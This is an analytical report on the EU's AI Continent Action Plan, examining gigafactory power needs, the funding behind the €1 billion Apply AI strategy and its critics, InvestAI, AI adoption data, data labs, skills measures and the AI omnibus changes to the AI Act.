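High electricity prices disadvantage Europe less than the debate suggests. Electricity for a large-scale gigafactory drawing its full 150 megawatts all year would cost about €109 million at the 2025 wholesale price, before network charges and taxes. At Luxembourg's price for the minimum size, the equipment would cost about €460 million a year over five years. If American electricity costs half as much, the site's electricity would cost about €55 million more a year in Europe, which would reduce its profits but not determine whether it gets built.

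Time is the harder limit. The largest American data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, while in Europe permits alone often take more than four. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years because the network was too full.

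The gigafactories will have to compete with many commercial projects for grid connections. In *Revealed*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) analysed thousands of planned sites and found that these could raise data centres' electricity use in Europe tenfold. Developers often apply for more sites than they build, so the true increase will probably be smaller. Euronews' *Could Europe's AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026) gives a lower estimate, that new data centres could add as much electricity demand as Spain has now. Running at full power all year, the seven gigafactories would use about 8 terawatt-hours, roughly 3% of what Spain uses.

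The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels doubts the forecasts behind the Commission's goal of tripling data centre capacity. In *Big tech/big threat* (2026), the group objects that no comprehensive assessment has examined the economic consequences or who will bear the costs. The Commission did publish an impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act, so the objection must be to that assessment's scope. The question of who pays is fair, because grid operators usually recover at least part of the cost of new lines from all their customers.

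China is building power plants quickly, but its chips are less efficient than the American ones Europe can buy. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reported in November that this construction could help China narrow the gap with the United States. China needs the extra electricity because its Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2 in the United States. European consortia can buy the efficient chips, but they can't speed up grid expansion. A medium-scale site expanding in 2029 needs 120 megawatts by then, and if that requires a new transmission line, work on the line should already have started.

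## The €1 billion for AI adoption and the charge of repackaging

The €1 billion for AI adoption comes from existing programmes, as the European Commission acknowledged when it announced the sum in October 2025. No public document seems to show that any of those programmes grew as a result. Critics call this repackaging, but they use the word for several complaints, some of which fit better than others. The clearly identifiable grants came to only about €18 million by December 2026.

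### What the Apply AI Strategy covers

The €1 billion is part of the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), adopted on 8 October 2025 to get more companies and public bodies to use AI. The Commission wants them to follow an "AI first policy", which means considering whether AI could help when they have a problem to solve, weighing the risks and building on European products. Euronews (2025) reported that Virkkunen said at the launch that businesses mainly used AI for office work and the Commission now wanted to bring it into industry.

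The strategy covers ten industries and the public sector, and the European Commission gave each project a target date:

| Sector | A main project | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and pharmaceuticals | Network of AI-powered screening centres | Q2 2027 |
| Robotics | Programme linking robot makers with industries that could use their products | From Q4 2025 |
| Manufacturing, engineering and construction | AI models and agents for factories | Q4 2026 |
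| Defence, security and space | Highly secure computing capacity for training models | Q4 2026 |
| Transport and cars | Self-driving services in selected cities | Q4 2026 |
| Telecoms | Shared AI platform for network operators | Q4 2026 |
| Energy | Models that forecast demand and balance the grid | From Q1 2026 |
| Climate and environment | Open-source model of the Earth system | From Q4 2025 |
| Farming and food | Platform for specialised farming tools | Q1 2027 |
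| Culture and media | Small studios for AI-assisted virtual production | Q1 2027 |
| Public sector | Shared toolbox of reusable AI software | Q2 2026 |

The full list has about 70 actions, so €1 billion averages roughly €14 million per action. Many cost far less because they are guidelines, studies or discussion forums. One of the cheaper actions uses the European Digital Innovation Hubs, more than 250 local centres that advise companies on technology. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for European AI providers*, the Commission invited AI companies to present their products to the hubs, which can then recommend them to local businesses.

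EU AI Policy Monitor's newsletter *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem*, published on the day of the launch, compared the sector projects to "a scattered wishlist from key European industries". That is a little harsh, since any strategy for 11 sectors will look scattered, but spreading the money this thinly does make it hard for any one project to change an industry.

### The screening centres

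The Commission's best-known project in healthcare is a network of centres that use AI to detect disease early, especially cancer and cardiovascular disease. The centres are also meant to bring screening to areas with few specialists and to test AI products under real clinical conditions.

Local testing matters because a model that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different scanners or patients. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women for breast cancer and 60 of them have it. If the model wrongly flags 5% of the healthy women, about 500 get a false alarm. If that rate rises to 8% on the clinic's own scanners, almost 800 do. A centre can discover this before using the model on new patients by running it on past scans whose outcomes doctors already know.

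The Commission plans to give the centres access to large sets of cancer images and genetic data through existing European networks. It also wants them to check whether products work equally well for women and men, since heart disease often presents differently in the two sexes.

The network's target date was more than a year away when the anniversary statement appeared in PubAffairs Bruxelles, though readers could easily have thought the network already existed.

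### Where the €1 billion comes from

An EU programme has a fixed total for the seven years of the long-term budget. The Commission divides that total into work programmes, which cover one or more years and contain the calls for which organisations apply. The member states and the European Parliament must agree to any increase in the total, but the Commission has much more freedom to shift money between subjects within it when preparing the next work programme.

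In the strategy, the Commission wrote that it was "mobilising around EUR 1 billion from its funding programmes". A footnote names four of them: Horizon Europe, Digital Europe, EU4Health for healthcare and Creative Europe for culture. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a list of calls that adds up to €1 billion, but some of the money is traceable:

| Programme and period | Call or project | EU money | Budgeted before the strategy | Moved or added afterwards |
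|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU4Health, 2024 | COMPASS-AI, groundwork for the screening centres | No figure in the strategy | Yes | No sign of either |
| Digital Europe, 2025–2027 | Further groundwork for the screening centres | No figure in the strategy | Yes | No sign of either |
| Digital Europe, 2025 | Generative AI for public administrations | €18.4 million awarded | Yes | No sign of either |
| Horizon Europe, 2026–2027 | Call of January 2026, partly for Apply AI | €221.8 million | Programme total only | Assigned after the strategy; nothing added to the total |
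| Horizon Europe, 2026–2027 | Four AI topics, November 2026 | €107 million | Programme total only | Assigned after the strategy; nothing added to the total |
| Creative Europe | AI models for storytelling and finding cultural works | No figure in the strategy | Programme total only | Unclear |

The three known amounts add up to €347 million, about a third of the €1 billion, and not all of it is for Apply AI. The January call also covered quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026). One of the November topics supports European AI products for low- and middle-income countries, which has little to do with adoption in Europe.

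The Digital Europe items are the clearest case of older money under a new name. The Commission adopted that work programme in March 2025, six months before the strategy, and the document for the public administration call was already available when the strategy came out. The Horizon Europe work programme, by contrast, dates from December 2025, so the Commission could still shape its calls to fit the strategy. It seems to have done so with the topic on speeding up AI use in key sectors, described in the European Commission's *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*.

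The published figures don't show what the Commission moved to make room for these calls. A fair comparison would need a list of the calls it would have written without the strategy, and no such list exists. However, the sum was well within what the EU was already spending. *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, by the American think tank CSIS, put the Commission's AI investment before February 2025 at around €1 billion a year. Spread over the three years from 2025 to 2027, the money for Apply AI is about a third of that per year.

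### Calls, grants and payments

The Commission counts the whole €1 billion as funding calls. The Brussels Times reported "dozens" of them at the anniversary. Some had not yet opened, such as the November calls, which opened seven months later and accept applications until 18 March 2027. The Commission normally aims to sign Horizon Europe grants within eight months of the deadline, which here means by November 2027, weeks before the current EU budget ends.

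Three projects for public administrations are the best-documented grants. They almost certainly come from the Digital Europe call in the table, which the Commission designed for up to four. The details are from Markeviciute (2026), in *Can the EU's GenAI ambitions survive contact with reality?*:

| Project | Countries | EU share of the cost | Purpose | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods and droughts | Italy, France, Spain, Greece | €4.4 million of €8.8 million | Predicting and managing disasters, informing residents | June 2030 |
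| Eunomia AI | Spain and 13 others | €6.9 million of €13.9 million | Generative AI in 25 administrations and at least 15 services | June 2029 |
| EuropAI | Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg | €6.9 million of €13.9 million | Shared tools for simplifying rules, urban planning and citizens' questions | June 2029 |

EuropAI has a head start because it builds on existing software, including a Danish platform that serves more than 28,000 employees. Eunomia AI plans to buy computing equipment for the University of Granada and use it to adapt open-source models. Its first pilots are planned for about 18 months after the project starts. Neither project is likely to change public services much before 2028.

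Together the three grants come to less than 2% of the €1 billion. The true total must be higher, since the January calls have probably produced winners and the healthcare project is under way. But the Commission doesn't seem to have published a total for Apply AI grants or payments. In November it held a conference to mark the strategy's first year. *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, its announcement of the event, covered a new award for start-ups but included no spending figures.

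Paying out the grants will take much longer than awarding them. EU grants usually start with an advance, and the recipient gets the rest in stages after reporting on its work. A project that ends in June 2030 will receive its last payment after that date, so money from the 2025 strategy will still be going out in the early 2030s.

### What critics mean by repackaging

Zuzanna Warso made the charge most directly in *Private Investors Are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026), writing that the EU announces a headline number and then assembles it by "repackaging already-committed funds". She also points out that the figure is old. In its first plan for AI, in December 2018, the Commission promised to raise EU funding to about €1 billion a year from 2021. That would come to €7 billion over the seven-year budget, seven times the €1 billion for Apply AI.

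Warso is right that the Commission presented existing funds as an achievement. But calling the money "already-committed" is an overstatement, because much of it was only earmarked in April 2026 and the November calls had not yet opened.

Six months earlier, EU AI Policy Monitor had accepted that the Commission was redirecting funds and asked what would lose out, since money from the existing budget means "substantial trade-offs that need to be explained or justified". This objection is hard to combine with Warso's, because renaming AI projects that the Commission would have funded anyway takes no money from anything else. If the Commission instead took the €1 billion from other research, AI did get more, at the expense of something the Commission hasn't identified. The traceable calls suggest that the Commission did some of each, relabelling projects in Digital Europe and EU4Health and probably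 redirecting some money in Horizon Europe.

Double counting would be more serious, because it would make the total wrong, but none of these critics shows that the Commission counted the same euro twice within the €1 billion. The Commission does clearly announce the same money repeatedly. For example, the call for public administrations was in a work programme in March 2025 and in the strategy that October. It was presumably also in the €1 billion of April 2026, and the winning projects made the news that summer.

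Readers who add up separate announcements can easily count the same money twice. On the day of the Apply AI launch, the Commission promised €600 million from Horizon Europe for scientific computing. According to its *Keeping European industry and science at the forefront of AI* (2025), this money will secure access to gigafactories for researchers and start-ups. The EU's first €1 billion for gigafactories buys the same kind of access and comes partly from Horizon Europe, so the €600 million may well be part of that €1 billion.

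Other critics are more concerned with what the money will buy than with where it comes from. Markeviciute warns of "AI-washing", in which projects promise innovation and deliver little, and calls for strict oversight and a larger role for companies that have built AI systems. In *The Apply AI Strategy*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asks the Commission to fund only technology that Europeans own and govern. Without that condition, a hospital or ministry could spend a European grant on an American model, which would increase the dependence the strategy is supposed to reduce.

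### The Commission's case for steering existing money

The Commission doesn't seem to have answered Warso directly, but it had already acknowledged her main factual point in the strategy, which said that the money would come from existing programmes. Press coverage of the launch also reported this. The April 2026 statement left it out, so someone who read only that statement could reasonably have assumed that the money was new.

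The Commission's first argument for the approach is that the €1 billion might encourage member states and companies to provide matching funds, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU rolls out 1.1 billion plan to ramp up AI* (2025). The three public administration projects do bring in one additional euro for every euro from the EU, but the grants require this, and much of the matching money probably comes from taxpayers too because the projects are for public administrations. Horizon Europe often pays the full cost of research projects, so those calls may attract very little other money.

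The argument for steering existing money is stronger. Research programmes tend to produce prototypes that never reach a factory or hospital, and the strategy's "acceleration pipelines" would fund the steps between prototype and use, such as testing a robot with the company that might buy it. Moving money from more prototypes to first installations could be worthwhile even if the total stayed the same. Setting a few priorities centrally may also prevent 27 countries from paying for the same basic tools.

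The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society in EU lawmaking, endorsed the strategy in January 2026. But it also wanted swift, concrete action, especially for smaller companies, according to its *Apply AI Strategy* (2026).

Steering the money to a new use is an improvement only if that use is better than the old one. EU AI Policy Monitor noted that none of the bodies created or expanded under the strategy has to measure whether the €1 billion has the desired effect. The Commission did plan an AI Observatory for mid-2026, with indicators of how AI affects each sector. Those indicators could show, for example, that AI use in farming has increased, but not whether EU grants caused the increase.

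### InvestAI's €200 billion

The same questions apply to the €200 billion InvestAI target. Open Future's *From AI Factories to Public Value* divides it into €50 billion of public funding and €150 billion from private investors and industry. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors, had pledged the private part over five years.

Some of the €50 billion public part is private money. It included the original €20 billion for gigafactories, according to Open Future's timeline of the plan. If private investors provided two-thirds of that €20 billion, as in the current gigafactory plan, around €13 billion of the public part would be private.

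The public sums behind the AI Continent Action Plan are much smaller:

| Public money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI factories and antennas, EU and states | €2.6 billion | Officially committed |
| Gigafactories, first phase, EU | €1 billion | Earmarked |
| Gigafactories, first phase, states | At least €1 billion | Promised |
| Apply AI | Up to €1 billion | Earmarked, with some grants awarded |
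| **Total** | **About €5.6 billion** | |

Even if all of this counts towards InvestAI, it is 11% of the €50 billion and less than 3% of the €200 billion. The comparison leaves out other EU and national spending on AI, so the real share is higher, but no public account seems to show by how much.

Every version of the repackaging charge applies more strongly to InvestAI than to the €1 billion. The Commission said that its first contributions to InvestAI would also come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, so an Apply AI grant could count towards both totals. The private pledges are even harder to check. A company that had already decided to build a data centre could include it in a pledge, and the total would rise without any new investment. To show that InvestAI had made a difference, the Commission would have to identify projects that went ahead because of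 it.

The Commission has since announced another large fund of this kind. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, reports that Virkkunen presented a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund on 25 November with a target of €50 billion and no fixed budget. The Commission hopes to attract six private euros for every public one, which would make the public share about €7 billion. The following night, member states failed to agree on the EU budget that is supposed to pay for both the fund and the gigafactories' second phase.

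Gupta concludes from past programmes that the EU succeeds when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and fails when it relies on private money it doesn't control. This pattern fits the AI Continent Action Plan fairly well. The supercomputers are late, but EuroHPC has bought and started several. The gigafactories fall in between, because the EU guarantees some demand but depends on private investors to build the sites. InvestAI depends on private investors for three-quarters of its total.

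### What the auditors found

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, published its only major audit of EU support for AI. It found that the EU had taken sensible measures but that they had done little to create a single European AI ecosystem. In the ECA Journal (2026), Mihails Kozlovs, the Court member responsible for the audit, described the result as 27 separate national ecosystems, with a few advanced countries such as France and Germany and many others at a very early stage.

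The auditors also criticised the investment targets, which dated from 2018 and were unclear about what the money should achieve. The EU wanted a total of €20 billion in public and private AI investment between 2018 and 2020, and later €20 billion a year. The auditors recommended that the Commission reassess these targets by 2025.

AI investment in the EU was ahead of the 2018 plan's schedule in 2019. The Commission's monitoring service estimated it at €7.9 billion to €9 billion, while the goal for 2018 to 2020 works out at €6.7 billion a year. Gupta counts the plan among the EU's failures because the 2019 estimate was only 40–45% of €20 billion, but the €20 billion annual target applied to later years. The gap between European and American investment more than doubled from 2018 to 2020, so the EU may have been on course for its target while falling further behind, which is a good reason to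 doubt the target.

Kozlovs argues that the findings are still highly relevant and that the next long-term budget is a chance to fix the main weaknesses. His article is a Court member's assessment rather than a new audit, and the Court doesn't seem to have audited Apply AI or InvestAI. But the €1 billion has no stated target for how many companies should be using AI as a result, a weakness the auditors would recognise.

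In a later report on semiconductors, published in April 2025, the auditors found it "very unlikely" that Europe would reach its goal of 20% of the world chip market by 2030. Gupta reports that the Commission directly managed only about €4.5 billion, or around 5%, of the roughly €86 billion that its chips law was supposed to mobilise. As with InvestAI, the Commission had set a goal for the whole industry while controlling a small part of the money.

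### Which companies use AI

The share of EU companies using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. These appear to be the newest annual figures available in early December 2026. They cover companies with at least ten employees:

| Company size | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 10 to 49 employees | 11% | 17% |
| Medium, 50 to 249 employees | 21% | 30% |
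| Large, 250 employees or more | 41% | 55% |
| **All** | **13.5%** | **20%** |

AI use rose by the most percentage points among large companies, but it grew faster in relative terms among small ones, by about half. The share of companies using AI varies even more by country than by company size. In 2025 it was 42% in Denmark, 38% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, compared with less than 9% in Poland and Bulgaria and about 5% in Romania.

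Kozlovs compares the EU average with 50–70% in the United States and China, which probably exaggerates the gap because surveys define AI use very differently. In autumn 2025, the US Census Bureau's business survey put American use at around 10%, although its question was narrower and its sample included very small firms.

The increase in 2025 can't be a result of the strategy, because Eurostat collects most of its answers in the first half of the year and the Commission adopted the strategy in October. The 2026 figures won't be much better evidence, since hardly any Apply AI grants had reached companies when Eurostat carried out that survey. The largest documented grants went to public administrations, which the company figures don't include.

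The statistic also does not measure how far AI has entered industrial production, which is the Commission's aim. A company counts as a user if it has adopted a single AI technology, so an accounting firm that drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as a carmaker that rebuilds a production line around AI. In *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, Shrishak questions the aim itself, objecting that the Commission treats every company without AI as if it were missing out. Some of those companies may have looked at the available products and found no good use for them.

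Even a successful programme of this size would be hard to detect in the EU average. The survey represents about 1.5 million companies, so the 2025 increase means that roughly 100,000 more of them were using AI than a year earlier, before the strategy had funded anything. To measure the programme's effect, the Commission would have to compare companies that received help with similar ones that did not.

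## Data, skills and simpler rules

Of the measures the Commission cites on data, talent and rules, only the AI omnibus has clearly changed anything. It postponed large parts of the AI Act, but it was still a proposal at the plan's anniversary in April 2026 and became law in July. The others, a strategy, an information office, a training programme and a help desk, exist, but there seem to be no public figures on what they have achieved.

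| Item | April 2026 | December 2026 | What can be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Union Strategy | Published | Several deadlines past or about to pass | A document; no effects yet |
| Data labs | First ones due by end of 2025 | No public count | Nothing yet |
| EU-India office | Open as a pilot | No public count of people helped | An office; no effects yet |
| AI Skills Academy | In preparation | Launched in June | A programme; courses still to come |
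| AI omnibus | Proposed | In force since July | New legal dates; savings unproven |
| AI Act Service Desk | Open | Open | A service; no usage figures |

### What a data lab offers

AI developers are running short of new training data. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) cites research suggesting that they could use up publicly available data between 2026 and 2032. Much of the remaining data belongs to companies, hospitals and public bodies, which often have good reasons not to share it.

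The EU has tried to solve this with "data spaces", shared systems with rules on who may use which data in a sector such as health or transport. It spent €336 million on 14 of them between 2021 and 2024 and plans to invest around €100 million more from 2026. Data labs are supposed to make the data spaces useful to AI developers. The first labs belong to the AI factories, so a company can get computing time and help with data in the same place.

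A lab's staff can help a company find data, clean and label it, and remove or mask personal details. They can also advise on data protection, copyright and competition law, and generate synthetic data, which has the same statistical patterns as real records but describes no real person. The strategy promises services in nine areas, although it lists one of them twice.

The European Commission gives the example of a company that wants to predict when parts of electric cars will fail. It needs sensor readings from many models, but the manufacturers worry about trade secrets and their customers' privacy. The lab could use federated learning, which works roughly like this:

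1. The lab sends a copy of the model to each manufacturer.
2. Each manufacturer trains its copy on its own sensor data.
3. The manufacturers return only the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The lab combines the changes into one improved model and starts again.

The readings never leave the manufacturers' systems, but parameter changes can reveal something about the data used to produce them. Every manufacturer also has to record its readings in a compatible format. The labs plan to help with both problems.

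Participation is voluntary, and data holders decide who may use their data, when and how. These conditions make sharing safer but don't give anyone a strong reason to share. A carmaker with millions of vehicles on the road may see little benefit in helping a start-up or a smaller rival. The labs will probably work best where no participant has enough data alone, as with rare diseases. They may not stay cheap, since the Commission wants the gigafactories to turn the lab model into a self-financing commercial service.

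The strategy scheduled the first labs to launch at the end of 2025. There seems to be no public count of working labs, and the April statement in PubAffairs Bruxelles does not mention the labs.

### The rest of the data strategy

The strategy also promised a forum for public broadcasters and AI developers and a project to collect text in smaller European languages, both by mid-2026. By the end of 2026, the Commission wants to open 30 million digitised cultural works to AI developers and propose a longer list of public datasets that governments must release free of charge.

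The language project adds to an existing collection of 477 billion tokens. The strategy calls this collection "comparable to leading AI training datasets", but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than 30 times as many. At 200 tokens per parameter, the collection is enough to train a model of about 2.4 billion parameters. It could still be very useful for languages such as Latvian or Maltese, which have little text online.

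Health data will take longer. The European Health Data Space is due to open most health records to researchers and developers from March 2029 and genomic data from March 2031, so AI developers who want to use these records across borders will have to wait until well after the current action plan ends.

The strategy also relies on a second omnibus proposal, which would merge four data laws into one and clarify when developers may train AI on personal data. It was moving more slowly than the AI omnibus and does not seem to have become law by early December 2026.

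### The EU-India office

The European Legal Gateway Office opened in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. It gives Indian students, researchers and IT workers reliable information on legal ways to move to EU countries, according to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Launch of the European Legal Gateway Office pilot*, 2026). The office also advertises jobs and courses and helps European employers and universities understand the Indian technology sector (Sheridan, *Launch of the European Legal Gateway Office in India*, 2026).

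An Indian programmer could use the office to compare the rules in Germany and Portugal before applying for jobs. The office can clarify the process, but it can't shorten consulate queues or get a degree recognised. Member states still issue the visas and decide how many workers to admit from outside the EU.

The International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the office. ICMPD's *EU and India launch online hub for ICT professionals* (2026) describes it as a one-stop shop for "up to 20 million ICT specialists by 2030". That figure almost certainly comes from the EU's target of 20 million such specialists working in Europe by 2030, wherever they come from. The EU had about 10 million in 2024, and a pilot office could not bring in the other 10 million.

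The office opened on time, but neither the EU nor ICMPD seems to have published how many people it has advised or how many of them have since moved. To show results, the office would need evidence that people found jobs in Europe who would not have done so without its help.

### The AI Skills Academy

The academy started a year late. The European Commission launched it on 30 June 2026, according to its *Three new academies launched at Digital Skills EU Days* (2026). The delay arose partly because the Commission only invited applications for the main project in April 2025 and planned to sign the grant in February 2026.

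The academy consists of two projects, one on using AI in important industries and the other on the skills people need to work with AI factories. Each has €7 million from the EU, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Sectoral digital skills academies*. The EU pays half the cost of the first project. If it also pays half the cost of the second, the two will cost about €28 million over three to four years. Even if all of that went on teaching, it would train only 14,000 people at €2,000 each.

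The industry project must create at least one bachelor's or master's programme in generative AI and test a full-time apprenticeship. It must also offer scholarships for women and support for women returning to work. Other universities will be able to add its modules to their own degrees, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Launching Europe’s future*.

A group called AISHA is building the academy. It has 42 full and associated partners, according to INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute and one of the partners. SCAI's *AISHA has lifted off officially!* (2026) reports that the partners first met in Rome on 20 and 21 May 2026, less than six weeks before the official launch. In August, another partner, the University for Continuing Education Krems in Austria, still described its pilot courses as future work. The launch therefore marked the start of the project, and the first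 graduates of a new master's programme are unlikely before 2028.

The action plan also aims to persuade Europeans who work in AI to stay or return, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. There doesn't seem to be an official EU figure for how many AI researchers arrive or leave each year. Eurostat counts information technology specialists, a far larger group that includes network technicians and web developers. Private estimates usually rely on LinkedIn profiles or author lists from conference papers, and the results depend heavily on who counts as an AI researcher. Without a starting figure, the Commission will find it hard to show that any of its talent measures has worked.

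### What the AI omnibus changed

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the system. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems used in recruitment, education, credit assessment and policing, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices.

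The Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have been guessing what inspectors would accept. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law, differs from the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, in several important ways:

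| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Six months after standards are ready, December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | 12 months after standards are ready, August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
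| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | No general duty on companies | Companies must support it, but no set level |
| Registering systems in high-risk areas that the provider considers low-risk | Required | Not required | Required, with less information |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

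Parliament wanted fixed dates to make the rules more predictable. The law uses the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so fixing them can only lengthen the delay. Under that proposal, the rules would have applied sooner if the standards had been ready early.

The delay will be permanent for some systems, because the high-risk rules don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect unless its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 can go on selling the same program for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The original act had the same exemption, but the later date gives companies another 16 months to qualify for it. High-risk systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

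The omnibus also extends some of the relief for small and medium-sized companies, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, to companies that have just outgrown that category. Machinery makers will follow the machinery safety law instead of most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

Some of the changes strengthen enforcement. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that these tasks, as it had proposed them, would need 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom could come from existing teams. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause. The bans on the most harmful uses and the duties on general-purpose models applied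 before the omnibus and still do.

The law passed quickly. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

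### Where the claimed savings come from

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million in administrative costs. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the main parts of the estimate:

| Measure | Claimed saving |
|---|---|
| Ending companies' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million |
| Applying the high-risk rules later | €68 million to €204 million |
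| Relief for companies just above the small and medium-sized category | €2.5 million |
| Everything else, by subtraction | About €4 million |

At least half of the saving thus depended on abolishing a duty that the final law only weakens. Without that item, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million. The final law probably saves somewhat more than that, because the weaker duty should cost less to meet.

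The Commission based many of its figures on its cost estimates for the original AI Act. A rough check suggests that the literacy figure of €222.75 million is at least plausible. About 300,000 EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, so it comes to around €740 per company, the price of a short course for one or two people. However, the estimate leaves out the benefit of staff learning to use AI properly.

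The savings from the delay are also hard to interpret, because Niestadt reports them as annual, but a company that complies 16 months late avoids only 16 months of costs. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus* calls the estimates for the whole digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided" and argues that negative effects could outweigh the savings. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes to the AI Act were technical. That justification is hard to accept for a law that postpones the act's most important duties by a year or more.

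A much larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, covers the Commission's entire digital simplification package. Quoting it for the AI omnibus alone overstates the omnibus's share many times over.

### Businesses and civil society groups

Industry groups welcomed the omnibus but asked for further changes. Niestadt reports that telecoms companies wanted a full year between the completion of the standards and the start of the high-risk rules. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, proposed the fixed dates that lawmakers later adopted. It also wanted companies to have a year instead of six months to start marking AI-generated content, but lawmakers gave them four months. Several business organisations also asked the EU to regulate AI in products only through the safety laws for each sector. Lawmakers agreed to this for machinery, and the Commission can reduce other overlapping duties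 where sector laws protect people equally well.

The businesses' best argument is for waiting until the standards are ready. Standards turn general requirements such as "robustness" into tests that a company can run, and a small company can't afford to build its compliance system once before they exist and again afterwards. This argument doesn't justify ending the literacy duty or the register.

Civil society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission not to reopen the AI Act. The consumer organisation BEUC argued that the changes went far beyond targeted adjustments, and objected to both the delay and the weaker duties. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in early 2027, but the applicant may struggle to prove a claim if the delay means the provider has no duty yet to test and document the program.

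The critics failed to stop the delay but won some important changes. Lawmakers kept the register, which lets the public see when a provider has decided that its own system is not high-risk. A group of organisations had asked them to do so in a February 2026 letter, and the EU's data protection authorities and a European doctors' association also wanted to keep it. The doctors asked for strict limits on using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data, to detect bias, and the final law allows this only where strictly necessary.

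The Jacques Delors Centre also objects that looser rules may further strengthen foreign technology companies in the markets they dominate. This would work against the action plan's goal of making Europe less dependent on them.

### The AI Act Service Desk

The AI Act Service Desk has a website with official guidelines, webinars, lists of national authorities and information on standards. It was running by November 2025. A small company that sells software for sorting job applications, for example, could use the website to find out whether its product counts as high-risk and which authority to contact.

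The desk's usefulness depends on how much guidance the Commission has written. In November 2025 the Commission listed 12 sets of guidelines it was still preparing, including basic ones on which systems are high-risk and what their providers have to do. The small businesses that responded to the Commission's consultation wanted support tools and guidance more than changes to the law, according to Niestadt.

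Under the omnibus, the Commission must now also use the website to publish practical examples of how companies can meet the literacy duty. No figures seem to be public on how many companies have used the desk, what they asked or how long they waited for an answer. The Commission could easily collect this information, which would show which parts of the AI Act companies find hardest to follow.
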